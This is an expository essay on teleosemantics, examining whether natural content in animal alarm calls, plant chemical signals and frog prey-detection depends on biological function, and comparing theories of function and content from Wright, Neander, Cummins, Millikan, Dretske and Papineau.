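# Must Semantic Content in Natural Systems Be Functional?

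## What is in dispute when people ask whether content must be functional?

Beliefs, maps and animal signals are about other things, and they can be wrong about them. According to teleosemantics, a family of theories mostly from the 1980s or later, both features depend on function, in roughly the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood. Critics reply that some natural states have both features even though this is not part of any function they have. The disagreement is easiest to see in three cases.

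The simplest example is smoke over a forest. Fires produce smoke, and little else in a forest does, so a person who sees the smoke can conclude that there is a fire.

Vervet monkeys, an African species, have different alarm calls for different predators. In *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) report playing recordings of the calls when no predator was around. The leopard alarm made the monkeys run into trees, the eagle alarm made them look up, and the snake alarm made them look down. Adults call mostly at leopards, martial eagles and pythons. Infants give the eagle alarm to many kinds of bird and the snake alarm to various snakelike objects, but they become more discriminating with age and experience.

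The last case is a plant that builds up its defenses after exposure to chemicals from a damaged neighbor. The book *Plant Sensing and Communication* describes plants as "eavesdropping" on their neighbors. The word is a metaphor, since plants have no central nervous system, but the book treats the exchange of information between plants as real.

Most people would say that an infant monkey makes a mistake when it gives the eagle alarm at a harmless bird. Nobody would say that smoke from a theater's smoke machine is mistaken, although the audience may be mistaken about it. The plant is a harder case. If an experimenter opens a bottle of the chemicals that damaged neighbors release, and the plant arms itself although no neighbor has been damaged, it is unclear whether the plant has made a mistake or simply reacted to a chemical.

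### Content, and how it differs from information

Philosophers describe the difference between the monkey and the smoke in terms of content. The content of a state is what it indicates, rightly or wrongly, to be the case, and a state can be correct or incorrect because it has content. Its correctness condition is what must be the case for it to be correct. For the eagle alarm, this is usually taken to be the presence of an eagle. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, identifies contents with truth or correctness conditions. "Correctness" is broader than "truth" because it also covers perceptions and maps, which people more naturally call accurate than true.

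A state misrepresents when the correctness condition of its content is not met. The infant's call at the harmless bird misrepresents if its content is that an eagle is near. The word "incorrect" here describes how the call relates to the world and implies no reproach or duty to do better.

Many philosophers treat the capacity for misrepresentation as a test of whether a state has content. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan quotes Fred Dretske as saying that a system's power to get things right is "something approximating meaning" only if the system can also get them wrong. The test requires only that error be possible, however often it occurs. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines monkeys so cautious that clouds and airplanes set off the great majority of their eagle calls. He argues that the calls would still mean "eagle," and that most of them would be false. So we can't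 determine a state's content by counting what usually causes it.

Smoke has something weaker than content. The standard treatment goes back to Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which distinguishes two uses of the verb "mean". "Those spots mean measles" is an example of what Grice called natural meaning. A doctor who says this cannot add that the patient doesn't have measles, because the spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but a passenger who says so can add that it isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake, because the rings keep their meaning even when what they mean is false.

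Natural information is roughly what Grice called natural meaning, though writers define it more or less strictly. On the broad definition, it is a reliable correlation between two states, such as smoke and fire. Dretske's definition was stricter. For him, one state indicates another only if the second actually obtains and, given certain background conditions, the probability of the second given the first is one. This makes false indication impossible. The broad definition allows exceptions, but smoke without fire only makes smoke a slightly less reliable sign of fire and does not count as an error.

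Teleosemanticists agree that natural information needs no function. A critic who shows that certain airborne chemicals correlate with damage to nearby plants has therefore found only natural information, which is compatible with teleosemantics. To challenge the view, the critic has to find content, which can be in error, without function.

Grice's account of the bus bell doesn't settle the matter either, because it relies on a communicator's intentions. Grice proposed that a person means something by an utterance roughly when they intend it to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognize that very intention. It is debatable whether any monkey has intentions that complex, and plants presumably have none. The content in this dispute can therefore be wrong, as the bus bell can, but it need not depend on anyone's intentions, just as the meaning of measles spots does not.

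The question is about natural systems because words and diagrams can get their content from people who interpret them. But if those people's thoughts got their content from further interpretation, the explanation would never end, so some states must have content that doesn't come from interpretation. Papineau calls this original meaning, and teleosemantics is meant to explain it.

One could agree that the explanation has to stop somewhere and think that it stops at consciousness. On that view, which Papineau describes as common among philosophers and rejects, conscious experience has an intrinsic power to present the world as being some way. Nothing in the definition of content requires consciousness, however. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* gives early visual cortex as a place where researchers find "subpersonal" representations, which belong to a part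 of a person's cognitive machinery and not to the person as a thinker. So saying that a state in a plant has content does not imply that the plant is aware of anything. A philosopher who grounds all content in consciousness will probably reject both teleosemantics and plant content, so someone can doubt the role of function without accepting that plants have content.

Finally, the dispute over function is mostly about indicative content, which informs, rather than imperative content, which directs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes this distinction from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. An eagle alarm may well mean both "there is an eagle" and "look up." Imperatives succeed or fail depending on whether the receiver carries them out, which is different from being correct or incorrect.

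### Why any content, and why this content?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates two things that a theory of content has to explain. The first is representational status, which is whether a state has any content at all and what makes that so. The second is the determination of content, which is what gives a state its particular content rather than some other content.

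The frog is the stock example in debates about what determines a signal's content. When a small, dark thing moves across a frog's field of view, the frog's visual system produces a signal and its tongue shoots out. Philosophers disagree about whether the signal's content is that there is a fly there, or frog food, or a small, dark, moving object. On Millikan's theory it is frog food, because catching food is how the tongue-darting mechanism helped ancestral frogs survive. Other philosophers find that answer too far removed from what the frog can detect. They can disagree about this while fully agreeing that the signal has some content.

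There is no such agreement about the plant. People dispute whether the chemicals or the plant's response to them have any content at all, so the argument about content without function is mainly about representational status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers on teleosemantics have tended to concentrate on what determines content, which may partly explain why status has had less scrutiny.

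The two questions cannot be fully separated, though, because a state with content must have some particular content. If a critic claims that a damaged plant's chemicals have content, we can fairly ask whether the content is that insects are near, that a neighbor has lost some leaf, or that an attack is coming. If the critic has no principled way to choose among these, the teleosemanticist has a reason to doubt that the chemicals have any content.

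### Three strengths of the claim

Teleosemantics holds that content depends at least partly on function. On this view, a state can be correct or incorrect because the state, or the systems that produce and use it, have a function. That function usually comes from past natural selection or a similar process such as learning.

That formulation has to be loose because the views it covers differ a good deal. It allows for at least three claims that are easy to confuse.

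The weakest claim is that some content is functional, meaning that some states, perhaps including the eagle alarm, have the function of conveying their content. Some critics of teleosemantics accept this claim, which is consistent with their position.

A far stronger claim is that all content is functional, meaning that whenever a state has content, one of that state's own functions is to have or convey it. Classifying states by their content would then be one way of classifying them by function.

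An intermediate claim is that content always depends on function somewhere in the system, though perhaps not in the state itself. A state might have no function of its own and still owe its content to the function of the mechanism that produced it, or of the receiver that acts on it. "Depends" here means that function is part of what makes the state have content. A monkey's call also depends on its heart's function, since the monkey couldn't call without a working heart, but that isn't the kind of dependence the claim is about.

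A nonfunctional semantic state has content, but having or conveying that content is not its function. A single genuine example would refute the claim that all content is functional, but not the claim that some content is. To judge whether it would also refute the claim that content depends on function somewhere in the system, we would need to know where the state's content came from.

Suppose that a damaged plant merely leaks chemicals, so that releasing them has no function of informing anyone, and suppose for the sake of argument that the chemicals still have the content that insects are near. They would then be a nonfunctional semantic state. But the neighboring plant's defensive reaction may well have a function, and if the chemicals have their content because of that reaction, then their content still depends on function, though in the neighbor rather than in the damaged plant. To refute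 the claim that content depends on function, a critic needs an example of content that no function anywhere in the system helps to explain.

It also matters whether the state under discussion is the chemicals in the air or the change they set off inside the neighbor. That change comes between a mechanism that detects and one that defends, both in the same organism, and a teleosemanticist could readily grant it both a content and a function.

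Teleosemanticists fall at different points on this scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the family in terms of dependence, and allows the relevant functions to belong to the systems that use or produce a representation. Papineau assigns the function to the representation itself, which he defines as a state whose biological function is to guide behavior in ways that suit certain conditions. Millikan more specifically requires a representation to pass between a producer and a consumer that selection or learning has shaped to cooperate with each other. Leaking chemicals would fail that requirement however much the neighbor used them. If they did turn out to have content, they would therefore be a counterexample to Millikan's theory, but not necessarily to a looser one.

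Ordinary human thought poses a difficulty for the claim that all content is functional. The belief that Saturn has forty-five moons, for example, did not help anyone's ancestors reproduce. Millikan answers that a new item can derive a function from the function of the mechanism that produced it. If so, the belief has a derived function of its own. A philosopher who doubts that derived functions are genuine can still accept the claim of dependence and say that the belief has content because the mechanisms of belief have functions.

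People also disagree about what could count as an example. Artiga, in *Signaling without Cooperation*, notes that theories of animal behavior usually attribute content to animal signals, and that many biologists and philosophers appeal to teleosemantics to account for this. Botanists likewise write of plants communicating. Such usage is some evidence, but it cannot settle whether these signals have content. Teleosemanticists generally aim to explain what content is, not what people have in mind when they ascribe it, much as chemists explain what water is, not how people recognize it. So a case in which it merely sounds natural to talk of content is not yet a counterexample to the claim that content must be functional.

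### This is not functionalism

"Functional" has a second use in philosophy that can cause confusion. Functionalism about the mind is the view that a mental state is a pain, a belief or some other kind of state because of its causal role: what causes it, and what it causes in combination with other states. This role consists in what the state is disposed to do, whereas a function in teleosemantics is what a thing is for. Papineau drew this contrast early on, in *Representation and explanation* (1984). On his account, functionalism covers only the structure of the cognitive mechanism, while an account of meaning must also cover the purposes of its parts.

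Damage shows the difference between having a function and having a causal role. The pineal gland, in the brain, has the function of secreting melatonin. If an injury leaves someone's gland unable to secrete any, the gland still has that function but fails to perform it. It no longer has the corresponding causal role, because that role consists in a disposition the gland has lost. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some classic statements of functionalism referred to a state's normal causal role, partly to allow for pathology.

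A nonfunctional semantic state may still have a rich causal role, and its effects may even keep an organism alive. For example, if certain chemicals happen to save a plant from insects, it does not follow that their function is to save the plant.

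## What separates a function from an effect that merely happens to help?

The heart pumps blood. It also makes sounds as its valves close, and doctors listen to those sounds to detect valve disease. Both effects can save a life, but biologists call only the pumping a function of the heart and regard the sounds as a side effect.

Usefulness can't be what makes an effect a function. Pumping and heart sounds are both contributory effects, meaning they can help a system survive, reproduce or exercise some capacity. But the sounds are also incidental, meaning that making them is not one of the heart's functions. An effect that is both incidental and helpful is an accidental benefit. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, lists three main requirements on a theory of biological function: it must distinguish functions from lucky accidents, allow for malfunction and help explain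 why a trait exists.

### Being there because of what it does

Many current answers go back to Larry Wright's article *Functions* (1973), which Godfrey-Smith says "decisively re-oriented" the debate (*Functions: Consensus Without Unity*, 1993). Wright proposed that a thing has the function of doing Z when Z is a consequence of its being there and it is there because it does Z. Pumping blood meets both conditions, since hearts pump blood and animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Heart sounds meet only the first, since animals would still have hearts if hearts were silent. In *Function without purpose*, Amundson and Lauder credit Wright with showing an appealing feature of this approach, which is that naming a trait's function helps explain how the trait came to exist.

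"There because" also fits effects that are not functions. In a well-known counterexample, the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist whose rubber hose springs a leak and releases chlorine gas. The gas knocks the scientist out before he can mend the hose. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, but nobody would call that its function.

Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, was more specific about the kind of history that counts. On her definition, a part of an organism has the function of doing whatever meets three conditions:

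- Parts of the same type did it in the organism's ancestors.
- Doing it contributed to those ancestors' inclusive fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on copies of their genes, whether through their own offspring or through relatives.
- Doing it caused natural selection to favor the genotype that produces parts of that type.

The first condition concerns past performance, so a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. The second excludes effects that made no difference to reproduction. It may not exclude heart sounds, because stethoscopes have helped save many people, some of whom later had children, so the sounds have probably contributed to the fitness of somebody's ancestors.

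The third condition excludes heart sounds. For selection to favor a genotype because of the sounds, some people must have had silent or less informative hearts and left fewer descendants for that reason. There is no sign that this happened, and animals had hearts long before stethoscopes existed. The leaking hose also fails this condition, because it has no ancestors and no genotype.

### Recent selection, and selection without reproduction

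Neander's definition leaves open how long ago the selection must have happened. This is awkward for traits that have stopped being useful. The distant ancestors of ostriches flew, and selection favored their wings for that reason, but it seems odd to say that an ostrich's wings are still for flying.

Modern-history accounts avoid this result by counting only recent selection. Christie, Brusse and colleagues quote two of them in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* On Paul Griffiths's 1993 version, an effect is a function if an explanation based on recent selection must cite it to account for why some of the population has the trait today. Griffiths defined the recent period as one long enough for the trait to have started to regress if it contributed nothing to fitness. On Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 version, the trait must exist now partly because earlier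 instances of it succeeded under recent selection. On both versions, ostrich wings have lost the function of flight.

All of these accounts involve things that reproduce. Individual neurons generally don't, but some last longer than others because of what they do. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, therefore allows a function to come from differential retention as well as differential reproduction. For example, an infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a quieter one. The habit of crying piercingly then outlasts the alternatives because it brings the father, and on Garson's view it acquires a new function within the infant's lifetime. If this is right, training might give functions to parts of an artificial neural network.

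The obvious worry is that if outlasting rivals is enough for a function, too many things have one. Hard rocks on a beach erode more slowly than soft ones, but a rock that crumbles hasn't malfunctioned. Garson first answered that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. Critics replied that rocks smashing into each other as they roll down a mountain would count as such a population. Garson later required the members to affect one another by using a common resource, as animals do at a water hole, which excludes the rocks because they don't compete for anything.

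This requirement excludes the rocks. It isn't obvious that it has any other purpose, but Garson argues that it also makes what counts as a population depend on facts about the world rather than on the investigator's choice. He also notes that restricting functions to things that reproduce wouldn't remove the problem, because clay crystals may undergo a kind of natural selection as they grow and split, and a crystal that fails to split isn't malfunctioning either.

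### One trait through time

Zebra stripes illustrate how an accidental benefit becomes a function. The leading hypothesis is that they deter biting flies, which for some reason avoid landing on striped surfaces. Christie and colleagues work through a simplified history in which a single gene controls the stripes, zebras reproduce by cloning, and the flies never change their preferences.

A mutation produces the first striped zebra in a plain population, and flies bite her less than the others. The mutation didn't occur because stripes deter flies, and there were no earlier stripes for selection to favor. On Neander's definition and the modern-history accounts, her stripes therefore have no function, and deterring flies is an accidental benefit, although it may be keeping her alive. Wright's view has the same result at her birth, but his wording leaves some room for doubt later. After a few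 bad fly seasons, someone could say that the stripes are still there because they kept her alive.

Next, she has striped foals. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a definition that seems to allow a function at this point. It requires a trait to be a copy of earlier traits that did the thing in question, and to exist partly because they did it. The foals' stripes are copies of their mother's, and the foals might not exist if flies had weakened her. Neander's definition requires selection to have favored the genotype, and one successful mother is weak evidence of that, since she may have been lucky. But striped zebras keep outbreeding plain ones because flies bite them less, and by the time the whole herd is striped, deterring flies is a function of the stripes on all of these accounts.

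No one has identified the exact generation in which a helpful effect becomes a function. Christie and colleagues complain that the usual definitions leave open how much influence selection must have had. On Griffiths's wording, even a very weak influence is enough, while Garson requires a few rounds of selection. Some philosophers conclude that functions come in degrees. Christie and colleagues' complaint is fair, but the boundary, though vague, still separates the first striped zebra, whose stripes merely happened to help, from the striped herd, whose stripes have a function.

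If the flies later die out, the stripes keep their function indefinitely on a literal reading of Neander's definition. On the modern-history accounts, they lose it after a while unless selection has started to maintain them for some other reason.

Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" in 1982 for a useful trait that selection did not originally shape for its current use. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) gives the example of feathers. Fossils suggest that feathers first evolved in dinosaurs as insulation. Any help they gave with flight was at first an accidental benefit, like the first zebra's protection from flies. Flight became a function of feathers once selection had favored those that worked better in flight and their structure had changed accordingly.

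García-Valdecasas and Deacon also discuss ostrich wings, which now help with balance and display. They call these uses incidental, but also note that the wings have developed features that make them better for display. If selection produced those features, display is a function of the wings on any modern-history account.

### What a part contributes now

In *Functional analysis*, Cummins (1975) questioned the assumption that a thing's function should explain why the thing exists. On his view, called the causal-role conception of function, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. To find it, we choose a capacity, such as the body's capacity to circulate oxygen, and explain it by the simpler capacities of the parts. Pumping is a function of the heart and making sounds isn't, because only pumping appears in that explanation.

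Causal-role functions do not depend on history. If we are explaining how the first striped zebra avoids bites, her stripes already have the function of deterring flies.

On a causal-role account, however, the same effect can be a function or a side effect, depending on which capacity we analyze. A patient, a stethoscope and a doctor together can detect valve disease, and the heart's sounds contribute to that capacity. In an analysis of it, making sounds is a function of the heart. Cummins thought that some analyses are more worthwhile than others, especially those in which simple parts combine to do something complicated and quite unlike what each does alone. This standard excludes many trivial functions, but the analysis of how valve disease is detected seems to meet it.

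Malfunction is harder to explain on Cummins's account. Like the damaged pineal gland, a heart in cardiac arrest has lost its causal role, so on a simple reading of Cummins it no longer has the function of pumping and can't be failing to perform it. A major theme of Millikan's paper is that accounts of function that leave out history handle such cases badly.

A defender of causal-role functions could answer that a heart is defective when it contributes less than hearts normally do. This works for rare diseases. But if a disease damaged nearly everyone's heart, damaged hearts would become normal, and we would have to say they were working properly.

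These two conceptions don't have to compete. Amundson and Lauder defend causal-role functions for some purposes in biology while accepting that selected-effect functions have their uses. Garson thinks biologists use "function" in at least two senses, and that his theory is about the only one that allows for malfunction. Neander (2017) draws much the same distinction in *Functional analysis and the species design*, but argues that neither sense is quite the one Cummins defined.

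### How much of the human genome is functional?

The choice of definition can make a large practical difference. In 2012 the ENCODE project, an international effort to catalog the functional elements of the human genome, reported biochemical functions for 80 percent of the genome. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if the DNA took part in at least one relevant biochemical event, such as producing RNA or binding a protein, in at least one of the cell types studied. News reports treated the result as the end of the idea of "junk DNA."

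In a fierce 2013 reply, Dan Graur and colleagues argued that selection preserves less than 10 percent of the genome. Where the sequence of a stretch of DNA matters, most mutations in it are harmful and selection tends to remove them, so the sequence changes more slowly than it would without selection. Most human DNA shows no sign of this slowing. Graur and colleagues accused ENCODE of using a causal-role definition of function when it should have used a selected-effect one.

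Both sides could accept that most of the genome does something biochemically and that selection preserves only a small part of it, so the gap of at least 70 percentage points was not mainly a disagreement about experimental results. Garson cites a 2013 paper by the biologist W. Ford Doolittle as showing how easily people confuse different senses of "function" when they make such estimates.

ENCODE's criterion was even looser than Cummins's, because a protein may bind to a stretch of DNA without contributing to any capacity of the cell that anyone wants to explain. The critics' method also has limits. It can miss DNA whose function is recent, or whose length matters but whose exact sequence does not. Such cases might raise the lower figure, but binding a protein would still not be enough to give DNA a function in the selected-effect sense.

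### Can selection draw the line?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon argue that some selected-effect theories cannot distinguish proper functions from incidental ones. Organisms pass on many traits that don't help them. The heart's redness is reliably inherited, as is its ability to pump. Some mutations leave the resulting protein unchanged and spread only because they sit in a useful gene. If inheriting a feature from successful ancestors were enough to give it a function, redness would be a function of the heart.

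They direct this argument at "bare" versions of the theory, which only require a trait to be a copy of earlier items that had the same effect. Buller, in *Etiological theories*, thinks these versions were probably shorthand for a stronger theory, and quotes Neander's definition as evidence. On the stronger theory, the effect must be what selection favored the trait *for*. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a toy that sifts balls by size. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, green balls collect at the bottom, but only because they are small. Similarly, hearts of another color would have spread just as well if they had pumped just as well. This seems merely to restate Neander's third condition, which is why it is a good answer to the objection as it stands.

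But García-Valdecasas and Deacon also argue that a trait's benefit comes first and selection merely preserves it, because selection can only favor a trait that already makes a positive difference to fitness. *Rethinking Functions* defends the related view that selection can favor an effect because the effect is already a function. On this view, the effect is a function because it contributes regularly to a biological goal such as survival.

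Selected-effect theorists can agree that the benefit comes first, as it did with the first striped zebra, but they deny that a benefit is enough for a function. Heart sounds give them some support. In countries with good medical care, the sounds contribute to survival quite regularly, so a theory based on current benefit needs another reason not to call them a function.

Another objection, from Christie and colleagues, is that selected-effect theories rely on too simple a picture of natural selection. One of those colleagues, Griffiths, helped to develop the theory. In the zebra story, stripes were always an advantage and spread until every zebra had them. Many traits do not evolve this way, because their value depends on how common they are.

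Their main example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches are aggressive and drive black-headed ones away from nest holes. But where red-headed birds are common, they waste time and energy fighting each other, and the black-headed birds raise more young. In the wild there are about three black-headed finches for every red-headed one.

A simple model called the Hawk-Dove game shows how such a balance can arise. Let V be the value of a nest hole and C the cost of a fight, with C greater than V. Two aggressive birds that meet can each expect (V − C)/2. An aggressive bird takes the whole of V from a peaceful one, and two peaceful birds get V/2 each. If a fraction p of the birds are aggressive, the average payoffs are:

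- aggressive: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- peaceful: (1 − p)V/2

These are equal when p = V/C. If the harm from a fight were four times the benefit of a nest hole, a quarter of the birds would be aggressive, although the biology of real finches is more complicated.

On a selected-effect theory, the function of the red-headed birds' aggression is to defeat rivals for nest holes. Christie and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why a quarter of the finches are aggressive, or why both types survive at all. To explain that, we need to know both when aggression helps and when it harms. They make the same point about plants that keep some of their seeds dormant for an extra year. Dormancy is an advantage because of how good years and droughts alternate, so an explanation has to include both kinds of year.

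Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that a trait's function is only ever part of the explanation for why the trait exists. Even in the simplest cases, a full explanation would also mention the trait's genetic basis and the available alternatives. We do need to be able to work out the function from the full history, and with the finches we can. If aggressive birds stopped winning nest holes, selection would soon eliminate them. Christie and colleagues dispute what the function explains, but they don't claim that the theory assigns aggression the wrong function. So their objection does little to weaken the distinction between functions and accidental benefits in cases like this one.

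But Okasha thinks there are harder cases, in which the population never stabilizes. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each color goes with a different way of competing for females. Orange males beat blue ones, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the frequencies of the three colors cycle. Each strategy has some effect that selection favored in the past, so a selected-effect theory gives each of them a function. Okasha thinks this is wrong, because at any given time most of the lizards are using a strategy that selection is working against. Requiring the trait to be useful now wouldn't help much, since functions would then keep appearing and disappearing with the cycle.

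Signals are especially prone to this kind of problem. An alarm call is useless if nobody responds to it, and responding is useless if nobody calls, so the value of each depends on how common the other is. Christie and colleagues conclude that selected-effect functions are a poor basis for a theory of representation. Shea (2024), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, answers that such a theory needs functions only to pick out the outcomes that natural selection has systematically stabilized. Okasha likewise sees no problem where callers and listeners have reached a stable arrangement. Where they haven't, he thinks the signals will usually lack content anyway, but a critic of teleosemantics need not accept this.

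## Why do many philosophers make content depend on function?

The best-known argument for teleosemantics starts from the idea that a state with content can be incorrect. A theory of content then has to explain which uses of the state are incorrect and why. This is difficult for a theory that appeals only to the state's causes. Many philosophers appeal to function instead, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform.

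### How a mistake turns into a meaning

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the name "crude causal theory" for the view that a state means whatever causes it. In the theory's strictest form, a state means that a cat is present if and only if its cause is always the presence of a cat.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. Most people would call this a mistake. But on the crude causal theory, her state can't mean "cat," because a fox has just caused it. It must mean something like "cat or small fox," and since a small fox is there, Joan is right. Anything else that fools her, such as a raccoon, is added to the meaning in the same way, so she can never be wrong. Fodor calls this the disjunction problem, after the "or."

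*Covariance II* points out that the theory also has to allow for cats that don't cause the state. This problem seems easier to fix, since many cats are out of sight.

One possible fix is to say that the state means only what causes it in good conditions. Joan wouldn't mistake a fox for a cat in good light, so the state's meaning would not include foxes. But we would then have to say what makes conditions good, and we can't define them as the conditions in which only cats cause the state, because that assumes the state means "cat."

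Millikan argues that attempts to explain purpose in terms of "normal conditions" can't define these as average conditions either. The average conditions across the universe are nearly empty space at close to absolute zero. We could instead average only over the conditions mice are in, but then throwing all mice except one into outer space would change what is normal for the remaining mouse. Its main disposition under "normal" conditions would be to explode. Millikan concludes that we must at least mention the conditions in which mice's dispositions have helped them survive, which is already close to appealing to a selected-effect function.

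A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, as the damaged pineal gland shows. Millikan compares this to a belief's being false. If Joan's state means "cat" because something in her has a certain function, a fox can cause the state without changing what it means.

This leaves open which thing has the function, and what the function is. The standard test case is again the frog. Its visual system sends the signal, and its prey-catching system, which turns the head and darts out the tongue, receives it. If someone flicks a speck of dirt past the frog and it snaps, was the signal wrong?

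### What the signal has the function of indicating

Dretske starts from indication, which on his strict definition can't be false. To allow for error, he proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. If the frog's signal has the function of indicating flies, it still has that function when dirt sets it off, so it misrepresents the dirt as a fly.

The function here belongs to the signal itself. According to Stich, Dretske thought a state could acquire such a function through learning. An internal state happens to indicate something, and conditioning then links the state to a movement because of what it indicates. From then on, indicating that thing is the state's function.

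Dretske illustrated a difficulty with this using ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria toward magnetic north, which in their habitat leads down to mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upward to their death. In that case, the magnets have misrepresented if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The same question arises for the frog's signal, since it indicates flies only by indicating small, dark, moving things.

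In 1986 Dretske answered that only a creature able to keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing can have states with determinate content. No fixed list of magnetic fields or light patterns would then cover everything that might set off the state. But this seems to exclude innate perception, probably including the frog's, and he later dropped it as a general requirement. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that the appeal to learning doesn't make misrepresentation possible. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also thinks Dretske fails to derive representation from correlation and function, though he thinks the failure hints at a better theory.

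Millikan also objects that indicating a fly can't be a signal's function. A selected-effect function is one of a thing's effects, but whether a signal indicates a fly depends on what caused the signal. One way around this is to give the function to the visual system, since producing signals when flies are present is something that system does.

### What the response needs in order to succeed

Millikan and Papineau look at what the signal leads to instead of what causes it. They usually call the sender a producer and the receiver a consumer. Papineau gives a general recipe, which works like this for the frog:

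1. The receiver responds to the signal with some behavior. The prey-catching system makes the frog snap.
2. The receiver has the function of achieving some end, which in this case is catching prey.
3. There is a condition in which that behavior achieves that end, namely that prey is where the frog snaps.
4. The signal's content is that this condition obtains.

Millikan finds the condition by looking at the occasions when snapping helped ancestral frogs in the way that explains why frogs still have the system. The condition is whatever the signal had to correspond to for the snapping to help. Snapping at dirt never helped a frog, so both philosophers count the signal as wrong when dirt sets it off, however often that happens.

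The frog's snapping also needs gravity and oxygen, but the signal surely doesn't mean that there is oxygen. According to several of Millikan's interpreters, only conditions specific to the signal are part of its content. This excludes oxygen, which the frog has whether or not the signal occurs.

On Millikan's theory, both the sender and the receiver must have functions. She rejects the common reading that the receiver alone fixes the content. Papineau's recipe begins with the receiver's function, and he infers from it that the sender has the function of producing the signal when the condition the receiver needs holds. That inference is safe inside a frog, where whatever feeds the receiver also benefits the sender, but less safe when the sender and the receiver are different organisms. The receiver's needs would still determine a condition, but selection might never have favored the sender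 for signaling it.

A false belief can also lead to success. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a dried-up stream and happens to find a pool on the way. Its false belief leads it to water, but only by luck. The belief's function is to fit the monkey's behavior to water in the stream, and the stream has none.

A false belief that helps *because* it is false is a harder case. Papineau supposes, without claiming it is true, that people's inflated views of their own social status have the function of keeping them enterprising. He replies that these beliefs also have the function of guiding people toward what they want, and that only this second function matters for content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 because they believe they are popular is likely to win only if the belief is true. This reply seems fair, because beliefs in general guide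 action but don't in general boost morale. But it means a state can perform one of its functions and still be false, so the theory has to specify which function fixes content.

### What the visual system responds to

Karen Neander thought that the content of perception depends on what the sender, such as a frog's visual system, has the function of responding to. The visual system responds to something when that thing causes it to produce a signal. Selection can only favor a sensitivity that ancestral frogs had. They were sensitive to small, dark, moving things, but their eyes couldn't detect nutritional value. So on her view, the signal means that there is something small, dark and moving.

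The speck of dirt is small, dark and moving, so on this theory the signal is correct. The signal can still be wrong, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand. Papineau finds this account of error too restrictive. He thinks Neander wrongly assumed that unhelpful surroundings alone can't make a trait malfunction in a healthy animal.

Neander also had to explain why the signal isn't about the light that reaches the frog's eye, since the visual system responds to that too. She answered that selection favored responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way around.

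Papineau and Millikan also differ over what the frog's signal means. Papineau says that it means "flying insect," whereas on Millikan's theory it means "frog food." The difference matters when a pellet of meat is flicked past the frog, because the meat is small, dark, moving and nutritious but isn't an insect.

| | What must have the function | Content of the signal | Speck of dirt | Pellet of meat |
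|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | The signal | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Millikan | The sender and the receiver | Frog food | Error | Correct |
| Papineau | The receiver, and through it the sender and the signal | Flying insect | Error | Error |
| Neander | The sender | Small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct |

A story by Paul Pietroski supports Neander's theory over Millikan's. Imaginary creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that puts them in a certain state when they see red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every dawn to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. Yet a living kimu may never have seen a snorf, and will walk into a crowd of them if someone plants a red flag there.

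Papineau replies that people tend to imagine the kimu with general-purpose vision, which the kimu could also use to find apples. In that case, his theory might give the state the content "red." If the state only ever leads the kimu to avoid snorf, he doesn't think it odd for the state to mean "snorf-free." But the red flag case is still awkward for him, because a kimu that walks up to the flag looks more like an animal that wants to see something red than one that has misjudged where the predators are.

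### Is there a fact about what the frog's signal means?

These disagreements suggest the objection that functions may not settle what the signal means. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, says a theory has this indeterminacy problem if it supports several contents where science and common sense support only one.

The problem arises because the same mechanism does many useful things. The frog's prey-catching system catches insects, which fills the stomach, which puts nutrients in the blood, which helps the frog reproduce. Selection favored the system for all of these effects, which leaves open whether the signal means "insect," "stomach filler" or "thing that will help me reproduce."

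Papineau borrows a reply from Neander's earlier work. Each part of an organism has a specific function, the most immediate thing it contributes to the larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. If oxygen doesn't circulate, the lungs may be at fault rather than the heart. Similarly, if a frog catches an insect but can't swallow it, the prey-catching system has still done its job. The signal belongs to that system, so its content concerns catching the insect and not later steps such as swallowing it.

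This reply deals well with the later steps, but it doesn't settle how to describe what the frog catches. The insect is a fly, is nutritious, is small enough to swallow and isn't poisonous. These facts all help explain why catching it was good for ancestral frogs. Artiga calls this problem vertical indeterminacy and thinks Millikan's theory doesn't remove it. Papineau's specific functions don't obviously remove it either, since we could describe the system's job as catching flying insects or catching food.

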